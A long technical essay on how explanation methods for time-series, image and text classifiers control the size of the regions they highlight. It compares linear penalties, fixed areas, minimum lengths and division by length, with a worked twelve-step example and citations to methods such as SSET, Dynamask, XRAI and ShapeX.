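
The 9 steps for SSET and the 30 for its rivals count different things. The 9 appears to be the size of a single window, while the rivals get 30 because they give every step a score, however small. In the paper's three importance maps for SSET, the highlighted region covers 23 or 24 of the 30 steps. Counting every step with a score above zero would therefore put SSET much closer to its rivals, at least in those examples.

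SSET does narrow the explanation by choosing among signals. In the accelerometer example, it highlights 23 steps of one signal out of eight, or about 10 percent of the 240 values in the recording. This narrowing helps a reader who would otherwise have to inspect every signal, but it comes from the swapping stage, not the bonus.

The rival methods can also produce short explanations. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), lets the user set the length of the explanation. Dynamask lets the user set the fraction of the input to highlight, and can also search for the smallest fraction that reproduces the model's prediction to a given accuracy.

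*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) reports a test on artificial data in which one third of the inputs were truly important. Dynamask marked 32 percent of the inputs as important, and integrated gradients marked 87 percent. An input counted as marked if its score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of this kind, neither method would automatically get the full 30 steps.

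On WESAD and MAHNOB-HCI, Dynamask failed for a different reason. Its scores stayed at their starting value of 0.5 for almost every step and signal. Fouladgar and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, whose output barely responded to small changes in the mask, so the learning procedure had no direction in which to improve. This is a limitation of Dynamask on this network, and SSET avoids it because it needs only the model's scores. But because Dynamask's mask barely changed, these results can't show whether its way of controlling size is better or worse than SSET's.

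LIME and integrated gradients were run with very little computation. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a recording. It used 50 copies per recording, whereas the original LIME paper used 15,000 in its experiments and 5,000 in a speed demonstration. A WESAD recording has 240 values, so 50 copies are too few to determine a separate weight for each value. Integrated gradients used 10 points along its path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, found that between 20 and 300 were usually enough and recommends checking whether the result is accurate.

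There was time to run LIME with more copies of each recording. If its running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 5,000 per recording would have taken about 100 minutes on WESAD, well under SSET's three hours. More computation might not have improved either method's results, since Fouladgar and colleagues had already found in their 2022 study of the same classifier that both gave low importance scores. They also found that the stability of the explanations varied with the methods' settings, which is a reason to try more than one setting before ranking the methods.

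The drops also don't seem to measure the same thing for each method. SSET's come from replacing the windows it tests. Fouladgar and colleagues attribute LIME's small drops to its "blind" perturbations, which suggests that they measured the drops on the random copies LIME uses to fit its model, not after removing the steps it ranked highest. A direct test would replace the nine highest-ranked steps from every method with values from the same borrowed recording and compare the drops. SSET might well have the largest drop there too, since it selects its windows by their drops, but its lead could not then be due to a difference in size.

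## What does the weight on size mean, and can a size limit replace it?

The simplest size penalty subtracts the same amount for every element a window covers:

score(w) = D(w) − λ|w|

With this penalty, each extra element always lowers the score by λ, unlike with SSET's bonus. A longer window therefore scores higher than a shorter one only if its extra drop, divided by its number of extra elements, is greater than λ. In the stress recording, the forty-second window lowers the probability by 0.05 more than the five-second window but is 35 seconds longer, so the extra drop is about 0.0014 per second. Anyone who prefers the five-second window is in effect using a λ above 0.0014 per second.

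If the effects of single steps add up, the penalty can move inside the sum. Writing c for the drop from replacing one step alone,

D(w) − λ|w| = sum of (c − λ) over the steps in w

A step now raises the window's score if its own effect is above λ and lowers it if it is below. The best window is the run of steps with the largest total of c − λ, which Kadane's algorithm finds in a single pass. The algorithm adds up c − λ from left to right, restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative, and keeps the stretch that gave the highest total.

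In the twelve-step recording with λ = 0.05, the total restarts at step 4, reaches 0.39 at step 6, falls to 0.27 over the three weak steps and rises to its highest point, 0.46, at step 10. The best window is therefore C, steps 4 to 10. With λ = 0.08, the total reaches 0.30 at step 6, falls to 0.09 and recovers only to 0.25, so the best window is B, which ends at step 6.

Window E ranks first when λ is below 0.01, C between 0.01 and 0.0675, B between 0.0675 and 0.15, and A above 0.15. Each boundary is the larger window's extra drop divided by its extra steps. For example, C adds 0.27 to B's drop with four more steps, and 0.27/4 is 0.0675. When λ is above 0.24, every window has a negative score, so the best choice is to highlight nothing.

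The single pass doesn't work for most real networks, because a window's drop isn't the sum of its elements' drops, so each window has to be measured separately. λ still means the same thing, since it depends only on comparing the drops and sizes of two windows. But its value depends on the units of size. If a sensor takes twice as many readings per second, the same stretch of time contains twice as many elements, and λ has to be halved to give the same ranking. If size is measured as a share of the sequence, λ has to be multiplied by the sequence length T, so 0.0675 per step becomes 0.81 for the whole twelve-step recording. Since a drop in probability can't exceed 1, no window longer than 1/λ elements can have a positive score. With a λ of 0.05, that limit is 20 elements, even in a recording of 640.

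### Penalties on size and on breaks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, applied a linear penalty to photographs. Instead of trying out windows, they adjust a mask step by step, with 1 meaning that a part of the picture stays and 0 that it is blurred away. They look for the smallest deletion that sharply lowers the score, by minimising

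score after deletion + λ₁ × amount deleted + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

The original score is constant, so minimising the first two terms is the same as maximising the drop minus λ₁ times the size. The third term grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it discourages scattered specks, which can affect the score through quirks of the network.

Their usual settings were λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01, on a mask of 28 by 28 cells. As the formula is written, deleting all 784 cells adds a penalty of only 0.078, so the size term mainly affects the choice between masks that leave nearly the same score. They raised λ₁ to 0.001 for locating objects and lowered it to 0.00001 in one demonstration. They also report that the method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the two penalties.

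Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks were small by fixing how far the score had to fall, without using the penalty. They set the required fall at 80, 90, 95 or 99 percent of the fall from blurring the whole picture, and compared the smallest boxes that achieved it. Their masks led to the smallest boxes on average. This comparison is easier to interpret than one between penalised scores because it is clear what was held equal.

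They also tried a rule for ranking sizes without a penalty weight. It blurs circles of different sizes, keeps the 10 percent that lower the score most, and picks the smallest of those. On about 20,000 photographs, the centre of the chosen circle fell on the right object 42.3 percent of the time, versus 37.5 percent for the peak of the learned mask. Circles of one fixed size did better than either, at 45.4 percent. This test measures how well a method finds the object, which may not be what the network relied on, but the results give no sign that a penalty weight is needed to find a good location.

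A year earlier, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had introduced a similar pair of penalties for text. They train two networks together, one that selects words and one that predicts a rating from the selected words alone. The rationale is therefore part of the model, whereas occlusion explains a model that already exists. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

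A break is any place where the selection starts or stops, so a phrase in the middle of a review has two. For beer reviews, λ₂ is set to twice λ₁, so each separate phrase adds the same penalty as four extra words, on top of the penalty for the words it contains. If two useful phrases are three words apart, selecting the three words between them is penalized less than leaving the gap, even if those words contribute nothing.

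The same arithmetic shows what the break penalty does in the twelve-step recording. Without it, a selection can be split into separate pieces. For example, steps 4 to 6 plus step 10 give a drop of 0.78 with four steps, while window C gives 0.81 with seven. With only a size penalty, the split selection scores higher than C once λ₁ is above 0.01. Adding a break penalty of twice λ₁ makes C score higher for every λ₁.

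Lei and colleagues tuned λ₁ until the rationales were "neither too long nor too short", using values between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for beer reviews. To find similar questions on a technical forum, they used values between 0.008 and 0.015, at least twenty times as large. The first task measures error as the squared difference between two ratings scaled from 0 to 1, and the second uses a ranking error. Because a unit of error means something different in each task, a value of λ that works for one model is no guide to the value for another.

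Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, addressed the practical side of this problem, which is that λ doesn't tell a user how much text the trained model will select. They let the user name a selection rate r, and training adjusts λ to reach it:

prediction error + λ × (expected share selected − r)

While the model selects more than the target share r of words, λ rises and increases the penalty for each selected word. When the model selects less, λ falls. To work smoothly, this adjustment needs an exact formula for the expected share of selected words, so they designed a probability distribution for the selections that provides one. When they tried the same adjustment with the yes-or-no selections of Lei's method, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

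On the beer reviews, their model selected exactly the share of words they had asked for, which was 13 percent for appearance and 7 percent each for smell and palate. Of the selected words, 98.1 percent for appearance, 96.8 percent for smell and 89.8 percent for palate were in sentences that people had marked as relevant. Their own version of Lei's method, tuned to select the same shares, reached 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 percent. Since the shares were equal, a difference in length can't explain the improvement. The model uses a single λ for all the reviews, so the target applies to the training set as a whole, and an individual review can get a longer or shorter rationale.

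Both penalties became standard in this line of work. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still describes them as the way to keep rationales short and coherent.

### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues later objected to the 2017 objective because its three terms, the model's response, the mask's area and its smoothness, are "not commensurate". Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to decide which mask is better. The objection is strongest for smoothness, since hardly anyone could say how much change in probability should offset a unit of roughness. It is weaker for area when the score is a probability, because λ is then the change in probability needed to justify including one more element. But their own experiments use the score before the network converts it to a probability, and a unit of that score has no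 fixed meaning.

Their replacement uses the same search as their test of nesting. The search fixes an area, such as 10 percent of the picture, and finds the strongest mask of that area. They then report the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen threshold, and call that mask an extremal perturbation. It is more informative than an ordinary mask because it implies that no smaller mask reaches the threshold.

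In practice, that claim depends on how thorough the search is. The search covered six areas, so an answer of 20 percent means that the mask found at 10 percent fell short and that areas from 11 to 19 percent were not tested. Within each area, the search improves the mask in small steps and may miss the best one.

Holding the area fixed is awkward for this kind of search, because it needs mask values that can vary continuously between 0 and 1. Counting the values close to 1 would require a cut-off for "close". Fong and colleagues sort the values instead. They arrange all n mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with an ideal list, which has (1 − a)n zeros followed by an ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

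R = ‖sorted mask − ideal list‖²

For twelve steps and an area of 25 percent, the ideal list is nine zeros and three ones. A mask that keeps exactly three steps has a penalty of zero, whichever three they are. A mask that gives every step the value 0.25 has the same total, 3, so a linear size penalty would be the same for both. But the sorted comparison gives the second mask a penalty of 9 × 0.25² + 3 × 0.75² = 2.25. The sorted comparison therefore fixes the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so the reader gets a definite region.

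This penalty also has a weight, but the weight plays a different role. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the search so that the mask matches the target area almost exactly. A mask that matches the area exactly has a penalty of zero whatever the weight, so the weight no longer determines how much extra drop justifies a larger mask. They handle smoothness by searching only among masks that are smooth by construction.

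### Area control in time series

Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the sorting trick to time series in Dynamask. Every mask value starts at 0.5, and the weight on the area typically grows from 0.1 to 100 across a thousand rounds. The early rounds mostly identify which inputs the prediction depends on, and later the area term forces the mask values towards 0 or 1. Another term penalises jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps, much like the break penalty for text. Its weight still has to be chosen by hand, and they set it to 1 in one experiment and to 0 in the others.

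They chose the area in three different ways:

- On artificial data in which 5 percent of the inputs mattered, they fitted masks at fifty areas from 0.1 to 5 percent and kept the one with the lowest error. Larger areas tend to have lower errors, so the upper limit did much of the work of keeping the masks small. They stopped at 5 percent because the error levelled off there.
- On artificial data in which a third of the inputs mattered, they tried eleven areas from 15 to 35 percent and looked for the smallest with an error below a threshold. Each recording took about 50 seconds.
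- On hospital records they fixed the area at 10 percent. With 31 measurements over 48 hours, that is about 149 values per patient, which is a lot for a doctor to read.

Thresholds can be hard to state. The one published for the second procedure is 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps everything. Under the paper's error measure for classifiers, no mask can have a lower error than this one, so no mask can meet the threshold as written. The experiment presumably used a different value or a fallback rule.

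Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, went back to a linear penalty because it isn't clear how to choose the area for complex data, and because trying several areas means training several masks. His method also learns the replacement values instead of fixing them in advance. On the second kind of artificial data, the method had an average precision of 0.885, compared with 0.711 for Dynamask, and found slightly more of the important inputs.

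This doesn't show that the linear penalty is better, since the replacement values changed at the same time. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported a precision of 0.88 for Dynamask on very similar data, almost the same as Enguehard's result for his own method.

Later comparisons suggest that controlling the area doesn't guarantee finding the evidence. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), Dynamask did worse than integrated gradients on a combined measure of precision and recall, both for heart recordings (0.328 against 0.418) and for an artificial dataset called FreqShapes (0.220 against 0.752). On another artificial dataset, 88 percent of the inputs Dynamask marked were important on average, but it found only 10 percent of the important inputs. An area set too small would produce this pattern,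 though the results don't show whether that was the cause.

Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, combine a limit with a penalty. Their masks cover frequencies as well as times, and the size term is

λ × max(share kept − r, 0)

The size penalty is zero until the mask exceeds the share r, then increases by the same amount for each additional element. A large λ makes r work as a size limit, while a small λ lets the mask exceed r, with a penalty, when the evidence is strong. Because size isn't penalized up to r, weak elements can fill the unused space.

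### Windows that no penalty weight selects

Part of the case for limits is mathematical, and it concerns the size-effect curve. For the twelve-step recording, the curve consists of these values:

| Size | Best window | Largest drop | Values of λ that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 10 (A) | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| 2 | steps 4 to 5 | 0.38 | none |
| 3 | steps 4 to 6 (B) | 0.54 | 0.0675 to 0.15 |
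| 4 | steps 4 to 7, or 3 to 6 | 0.55 | none |
| 5 | steps 4 to 8, among others | 0.56 | none |
| 6 | steps 5 to 10 | 0.63 | none |
| 7 | steps 4 to 10 (C) | 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.0675 |
| 12 | steps 1 to 12 (E) | 0.86 | below 0.01 |

Sizes 8 to 11 each add 0.01 to the drop and can only tie with C and E, when λ is exactly 0.01.

Suppose someone wants the smallest window with a drop of at least 0.6. That window is steps 5 to 10, with a drop of 0.63. A linear penalty ranks it above B, which has three fewer steps and a drop 0.09 smaller, only if λ is below 0.03. It ranks above C, which has one more step and a drop 0.18 larger, only if λ is above 0.18. No λ satisfies both conditions, so a linear penalty can't select this window.

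Choosing a window with a linear penalty is like lowering a straight line of slope λ onto the curve and taking the first point it touches. That point is always on the upper convex hull, which is the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. Between sizes 3 and 7, the hull is straight and rises from 0.54 to 0.81. At size 6 it is at 0.7425, above the best six-step window's 0.63, so the lowered line can't touch that window's point.

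Adjusting λ automatically doesn't remove this limit for a single recording. If training aimed for half of the twelve steps, λ would settle near 0.0675, where B and C tie. Choosing C three quarters of the time and B the rest would give an average size of six, but neither window has six steps. The penalty from Frehr and colleagues can select a six-step window, steps 5 to 10, which scores higher than both B and C when r is one half and the penalty for each step beyond the sixth is above 0.18.

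Whether missing this window is a loss depends on its purpose. Steps 5 to 10 leave out step 4, a strong part of the cluster, and include three steps that hardly matter. One more step would add 0.18 to the drop, so C is better for a reader with no strict limit, and a linear penalty correctly excludes the shorter window. But if a screen has room for only six steps, or a protocol requires the shortest window that gives a drop of 0.6, steps 5 to 10 are the correct choice and a linear penalty can't select them.

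Using the same λ for every recording also helps when a doctor has time to view only a limited number of seconds across a hundred recordings. It selects the windows with the largest total drop for the total number of seconds shown. Any set of windows with a larger total drop and no more seconds would have a higher total score, so the penalty would have selected it instead. A fixed limit of five seconds per recording doesn't guarantee this, because it allows as much time for recordings with little evidence as for those with a lot. The argument assumes that a drop of 0.1 is worth the same in every recording.

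### Choosing a budget, a target or the whole curve

An area or a threshold is also a free choice. Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off from the search, but a user still has to choose which areas to try, what score counts as enough and how smooth the masks should be. In one of their tests, they used areas from 2.5 to 20 percent for one collection of photographs and from 1.8 to 10 percent for another, because the objects in the second were smaller. People can discuss these choices without knowing the model, which is an advantage over λ. A nurse, for example, would understand a limit of ten seconds but probably not a λ of 0.0014 per second.

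A size budget suits cases where the limit is set externally, such as by screen space or the reader's time. It also makes comparisons between explanation methods fair, as in the tests on beer reviews. However, a search for the largest drop will use up the budget even when the evidence doesn't require it. With a budget of five steps, the best window in the twelve-step recording has a drop of 0.56 and consists of B plus two steps that add only 0.01 each. A sensible addition is to accept a shorter window if its drop is within, say, 0.03 of the best.

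A target drop lets the size vary with the evidence. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use a version of it for text. They train a small network to keep as few words as possible while the model's output stays within a margin of the original that the user chooses. A small change in the target can change the size a lot. In the twelve-step recording, raising the target from 0.54 to 0.57 doubles the window from three steps to six.

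De Cao and colleagues also point out that the smallest selection that meets a target may misrepresent how the model works. They trained a network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient selection always returned a single digit, since one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer as the full list. But the network had to count all the 8s and 1s to solve the task.

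Stating the target as a share of the drop from replacing the whole input lets it adapt to confident and unconfident predictions. In the twelve-step recording, 70 percent of the full drop is 0.602, which selects steps 5 to 10. This works only if replacing the whole input gives a sensible drop, and replacing it with random letters sometimes didn't in the DNA models.

Showing the whole curve lets readers make the choice themselves. Lei and colleagues and Bastings and colleagues both plotted prediction error against the share of text selected, so a reader can see how much a shorter rationale would increase the error. For a single recording, the curve also shows where extra length starts to add little. In the twelve-step example, it flattens after three steps and again after seven, which suggests that B and C are the two windows worth considering.

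The main drawback is the amount of computation. The exact curve takes 78 windows for twelve steps but 205,120 for 640 samples. Fong and colleagues needed 1,600 rounds of adjustment for each of their six areas, or 9,600 per photograph. Trying a few values of λ takes less computation, but in the twelve-step recording it would find only the points at sizes 1, 3, 7 and 12. A line through them would show a steady gain between three steps and seven, although 0.25 of the 0.27 gain comes from the last two steps.

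## What happens when the score is divided by length?

A penalty needs a weight, and a size limit needs a limit. Dividing the drop by the number of elements appears to need neither:

drop per element = D(w) / |w|

In the stress recording, the drop in the probability of stress is 0.08 per second for the five-second window and about 0.011 for the forty-second window, so the shorter window ranks first. But a one-second window with a drop of 0.09 would rank above both, even though it leaves the probability at 0.81. In the twelve-step recording, the drop per step is 0.24 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.116 for C and 0.072 for E, the reverse of the raw ranking.

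Whether dividing the score by length helps depends on where the windows come from. A search over all possible windows tends to select very short ones, but if another procedure has already cut the sequence into segments, division can correct a real error.

### Why a free search ends at one step

When the effects of individual steps add up, dividing a window's prediction drop by its length gives the average effect of its steps. An average can't exceed its largest value, so no window can score higher than the strongest single step. In the twelve-step recording that step is A, and it would still score highest if the cluster at steps 4 to 6 were ten steps long. A is also the last window to keep a positive score as the weight of a linear penalty rises, so dividing by length selects the same window as the largest penalty weight that still selects anything.

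Even if the effects of the steps don't add up exactly, a single step still has the largest drop per step as long as no window's drop is larger than the sum of its steps' drops. This is common when the score is already near its floor. Repeated evidence is the exception. Suppose that steps 2 and 11 contain the same evidence, so that replacing either one changes nothing but replacing both lowers the score by 0.60. The window from step 2 to step 11 then has a drop of 0.06 per step, while every window that leaves out either step has a drop of zero, so division selects this ten-step window.

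Dividing by length also reverses the effect of noise. The sum of independent random changes grows only as √|w|, so the change per step shrinks as 1/√|w|. In a recording that contains no evidence, the raw drop will tend to be largest for a long window and the drop per step for a very short one. Dividing by √|w| instead would put random changes on the same scale at every length, which is a simple way to judge a window against others of its length.

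### Setting a minimum length

The usual remedy is to consider only windows of at least L elements. Biologists needed such a rule to find stretches of DNA rich in G and C. In *Linear-Time Algorithms for Computing Maximum-Density Sequence Segments with Bioinformatics Applications*, Goldwasser, Kao and Lu describe an early scoring rule from Huang (1994) that gives each G–C pair 1 − p points and each A–T pair −p points. This is a linear length penalty with weight p. Huang noticed that the rule tended to return stretches much longer than the minimum, and also studied maximising the average.

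When a window must contain at least L elements, the highest average can always be reached with at most 2L − 1 elements. *Finding Maximally Dense Segments* gives the short proof. Any window of 2L or more elements can be cut in the middle into two halves of at least L elements each. The average of the whole lies between the averages of the halves, so at least one half has an average as high as the whole. Repeating the cut on that half eventually leaves a window of fewer than 2L elements with an average at least as high as the original.

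The best window can still be longer than the minimum, as the twelve-step recording shows:

| Minimum length | Best window | Drop per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 10 (A) | 0.240 |
| 2 | steps 4 to 5 | 0.190 |
| 3 | steps 4 to 6 (B) | 0.180 |
| 4 | steps 3 to 6, or 4 to 7 | 0.138 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | steps 4 to 10 (C) | 0.116 |

With a minimum of five, the best window has seven steps, because two more steps are enough to reach the strong evidence at step 10. With a minimum of four, the best window is B plus a step that hardly matters. Dividing by length still requires choosing a number, because the minimum length now determines which of A, B and C is favored.

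The simplest search tries every length from L to 2L − 1 at every starting position. If the computer first stores running totals, each average takes one subtraction and one division, so the work grows with n × L for a sequence of n elements. Lin, Jiang and Chao later reduced this to n × log L. After the first L elements, their method extends a window only by whole blocks, chosen so that the average rises to a peak and then falls as blocks are added. It finds the peak by repeatedly halving the search range.

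Goldwasser and colleagues reduced the work to a multiple of n with a method that moves the starting position from right to left. Suppose the best window from one start ends at step 40. A window that starts earlier and has its best end beyond step 40 can't have a higher average than the one already found, so the search never needs to go past step 40 again. The total work stays proportional to n because both ends only move left.

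They also allow elements of different widths. This would suit text, where an explanation might be made of whole sentences but its length counted in words. Their method is slower for such elements when a maximum length is added. Chung and Lu (2008), in *An Optimal Algorithm for the Maximum-Density Segment Problem*, removed this slowdown with a method that can also process a sequence as it arrives.

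A reader may want several windows instead of one. *Algorithms for the Problems of Length-Constrained Heaviest Segments* (2011) extends the search to the k windows with the highest averages, given a minimum and a maximum length. In the twelve-step recording with a minimum length of three, however, the three best windows are B, B plus step 3, and B plus step 7. All three contain B, so a useful list would have to exclude overlapping windows.

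All these algorithms start from a list of fixed numbers, one per element. If a network's single-step drops don't sum to the drop for a whole window, someone could still run the algorithms on them and then measure the chosen window by replacing all of it. The limit of 2L − 1 also saves work when every window is measured directly. With a minimum length of 64 in a recording of 640 samples, it leaves 34,912 windows to test instead of 166,753. But the halving argument fails if a window's drop is larger than the drops of its halves combined. With the same evidence at steps 2 and 11 and a minimum length of three, a search limited to windows of at most five steps would find only drops of zero.

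### Segments fixed in advance

When the segments are already fixed, a search can't trim one down to its strongest step. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) applies division to fixed regions of photographs. It splits each picture into regions of similar colour at six different scales and scores every pixel with integrated gradients. Starting from an empty selection, it repeatedly adds the region with the highest total score per unit of area. It ranks the regions in the order it adds them, so a small bird can come before a large stretch of sky.

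A tiny fragment could still get the highest score because of one extreme pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues ignore regions under 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels to include the edges of objects. They also showed that the scores of single pixels can be unreliable. In artificial two-pixel images where both pixels were equally important to the correct answer, integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero. Totals over regions were more reliable in their examples, which is another reason to set a minimum size.

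In time series, the case for dividing by length comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are segments and the payoff is the model's score. All segments are first replaced with filler, then restored one at a time. A segment's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that segment is restored, taken over all possible orders. The values of all the segments add up to the original score minus the score with filler everywhere.

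Calculating SHAP values exactly requires a model run for every combination of segments. Twelve separate time steps have 4,096 combinations and four segments have 16, so researchers group time points before calculating the values. Many evaluations still need a score for each time point, and a common way to get one is to copy the segment's value to every point in it. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* that this counts the value |S| times, where |S| is the number of points in segment S. They divide the value by |S| instead, so that the points add up to the segment's value.

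The twelve-step recording shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a segmentation method has cut it into four uneven pieces. Because the effects add up, each piece's Shapley value is simply its drop:

| Segment | Length | Shapley value | Total after copying | Value per step after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| Steps 4 to 9 | 6 | 0.57 | 3.42 | 0.095 |
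| Step 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Steps 11 to 12 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| All | 12 | 0.86 | 3.79 | |

Copying the segment's score to each step gives steps 4 to 9 a score of 0.57 each and ranks all six above step 10, although three of them have almost no effect. Dividing the score by the segment's length correctly puts step 10 first. But steps 5 and 8 both get 0.095, although their true effects are 0.20 and 0.01. A strong step will also look weak if it is in a long segment whose other steps have little effect, because the score is divided equally among all the steps.

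Papadeas and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets of hand gestures, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise and the brightness of stars, with recordings from 150 to 4,767 time points long. They used four classifiers and eight ways of cutting up a recording, one into equal pieces and seven at detected changes in the signal. They then evaluated the results in two ways, both of which replace time points in order of importance. The first inserts random values or averages and ignores points with negative scores. The second inserts values from the average recording of a different class, and also runs the process in reverse to measure how quickly the prediction recovers.

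Dividing by length improved the scores in most cases. The gains were largest for the eye movement and star data, where segment lengths were most uneven. Equal segments gained almost nothing, because dividing every value by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. This pattern would be expected if length caused the error.

Part of the gain comes from how the evaluations work. Both measure how far the prediction has fallen after a given share of the points is removed, so they favour a ranking that puts the most evidence per point first. In the table above, replacing the first six steps of the divided ranking gives an average drop of 0.715 if ties are broken at random, compared with 0.57 for the copied ranking. The undivided value is the right one for finding which whole segment contributed most, and it ranks steps 4 to 9 first.

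Equal segments often did as well as the other seven methods or better, and they take no effort to compute. The exceptions depended on the replacement value. On the star data with one of the networks, three methods that produced very uneven segments did better than the rest when the overall average replaced the points, but worse when random noise did. With equal segments, it makes little difference whether a segment's score is divided by its length or copied to each point, but a boundary may split the evidence.

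### Uneven segments in ShapeX and CoLaX

*ShapeX* tries to avoid badly placed boundaries by learning short patterns that help to separate the classes, and then marking the parts of a recording that match them. These segments vary in length, because each one extends over the steps where the match exceeds a threshold. The method calculates a Shapley value φ for each segment and gives every step in it a score of

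|φ| / segment length

The formula first appears in an appendix on segments of equal length, where dividing by length doesn't change the ranking. The method also applies it to the learned segments, whose lengths differ, so the division affects how they rank.

In tests on two real datasets, *ShapeX* did better with its learned segments than with equal ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of equal segments in the study by Papadeas and colleagues, which compared them with seven methods that look for changes in the signal without using class information, since those changes may not matter to the classifier.

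*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design. It also uses the rest of the recording when it selects segments, since the same spike in a heart trace may mean different things during exercise and at rest. It gives each step the largest |φ| of any segment that covers it, without dividing by length, and then rescales the scores so that the highest is 1.

The two formulas rank different segments highest among the four uneven segments above. The ShapeX formula scores step 10 at 0.24 and steps 4 to 9 at 0.095, while the CoLaX formula scores step 10 at 0.42 and steps 4 to 9 at 1. Both formulas ignore the sign of the Shapley value, so a segment that counts against the prediction can rank as highly as one that supports it. If some Shapley values are negative, the scores no longer add up to the total, even after division.

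CoLaX nevertheless matched the known locations of the evidence better than ShapeX in most tests. On four artificial datasets, CoLaX scored between 0.723 and 0.977 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while ShapeX scored between 0.610 and 0.811. On heart recordings, CoLaX scored only slightly higher, 0.741 against 0.723, and ShapeX did better on separate measures of precision and recall.

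The two methods also choose different segments, so these results don't show that copying is better than dividing. The choice of segments matters a great deal on one artificial dataset, where Zhang and colleagues' score fell from 0.933 to 0.290, far below the 0.641 for ShapeX, when they removed the part of their method that takes account of the whole recording. The learned patterns in these datasets are all 100 steps long, and if the resulting segments have similar lengths, dividing by length would change little. A direct test would keep the segments fixed and change only the formula.

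### Comparing size with the probability that remains

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, divide in the other direction. They measure the probability that remains when the classifier sees only the selected region, and compare it with the region's size:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the region's share of the picture, p is the remaining probability, and lower scores are better. Computing p involves cutting out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole region and enlarging it to the size the classifier accepts. Cropping keeps a mask's fine texture from affecting the prediction. Stretching a piece of a sensor recording would change its speed, so the example below keeps the window in place and puts filler around it.

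In the twelve-step recording, the model scores 0.04 when filler replaces everything, so the probability for a window kept alone is 0.04 plus its drop. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Window | Share of the sequence | Probability when kept alone | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.083 | 0.28 | −1.21 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.58 | −0.84 |
| C | 0.583 | 0.85 | −0.38 |
| E | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

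The order is the same as for drop per step. Above the floor of 0.05, s equals log(a/p), so ranking by s is the same as ranking by probability per unit of size. A ranks first even though the model assigns its original prediction a probability of only 0.28 given A alone.

The formula has no visible penalty weight, but giving the logarithms of size and probability equal weight is as much a decision about length as choosing a value of λ. With equal weights, halving the size makes up for halving the probability. Going from B to C multiplies the size by 2.33 and the probability by only 1.47, so B scores better. C would score better if the logarithm of size had less than 0.45 times the weight of the logarithm of probability.

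Dabkowski and Gal interpret the score as the "concentration of information" in the region. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log(p) units of information, so an unlikely event carries more. The score is the information in an event of probability p, the classifier's confidence, minus that in an event of probability a, the region's share of the picture's area. This share can count as a probability because it is the chance that a randomly chosen point falls inside the region. A negative score means that the classifier's confidence is larger than the region's share of the picture. The analogy is helpful, but nothing in information theory requires a reader to value confidence and area equally.

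The floor of 5 percent prevents the score from rewarding regions that contain almost nothing. As a region shrinks to nothing, log(a) falls without limit, but p levels off at the probability the model gives a blank input. Suppose a single sample out of 640, kept alone, leaves a probability of 0.05, while a window of 64 samples leaves 0.85. Without the floor, the single sample would score −3.47 and beat the window, which scores −2.14. With the floor, the single sample scores 0. Shrinking a region below 5 percent, which is 32 samples here, doesn't improve its score, so the floor works much like a minimum length.

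The floor isn't enough if the model gives a blank input a high score. Han and Kim's model for the protein CTCF gave 0.596 to an input in which every letter was unknown. Keeping nothing would then score s = log(0.05/0.596) = −2.48, which is better than the −2.30 for a window that covers a tenth of the sequence and leaves a probability of 1. Subtracting the blank score from p before taking the logarithm would fix this. In the twelve-step recording, the measure would then be drop per step again.

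On a large collection of photographs, the average score (lower is better) was 1.366 for the whole picture, 0.645 for a centre box covering half of it, and 0.318 for regions chosen by Dabkowski and Gal's method. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.284. The centre box is the same for every photograph, yet it improves on the whole picture by 0.721. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 of that improvement, which is the logarithm of 2. We therefore can't learn much about where the evidence is from a method's result unless it scores well below 0.645.

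Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, object that the score penalises marking a whole dog instead of only its face, since the face is enough for the classifier. They propose measuring how much of the highlighting falls inside a box around the object. This measure would reward marking the whole dog even if the network used only the face, so it tests agreement with people more than faithfulness to the model.

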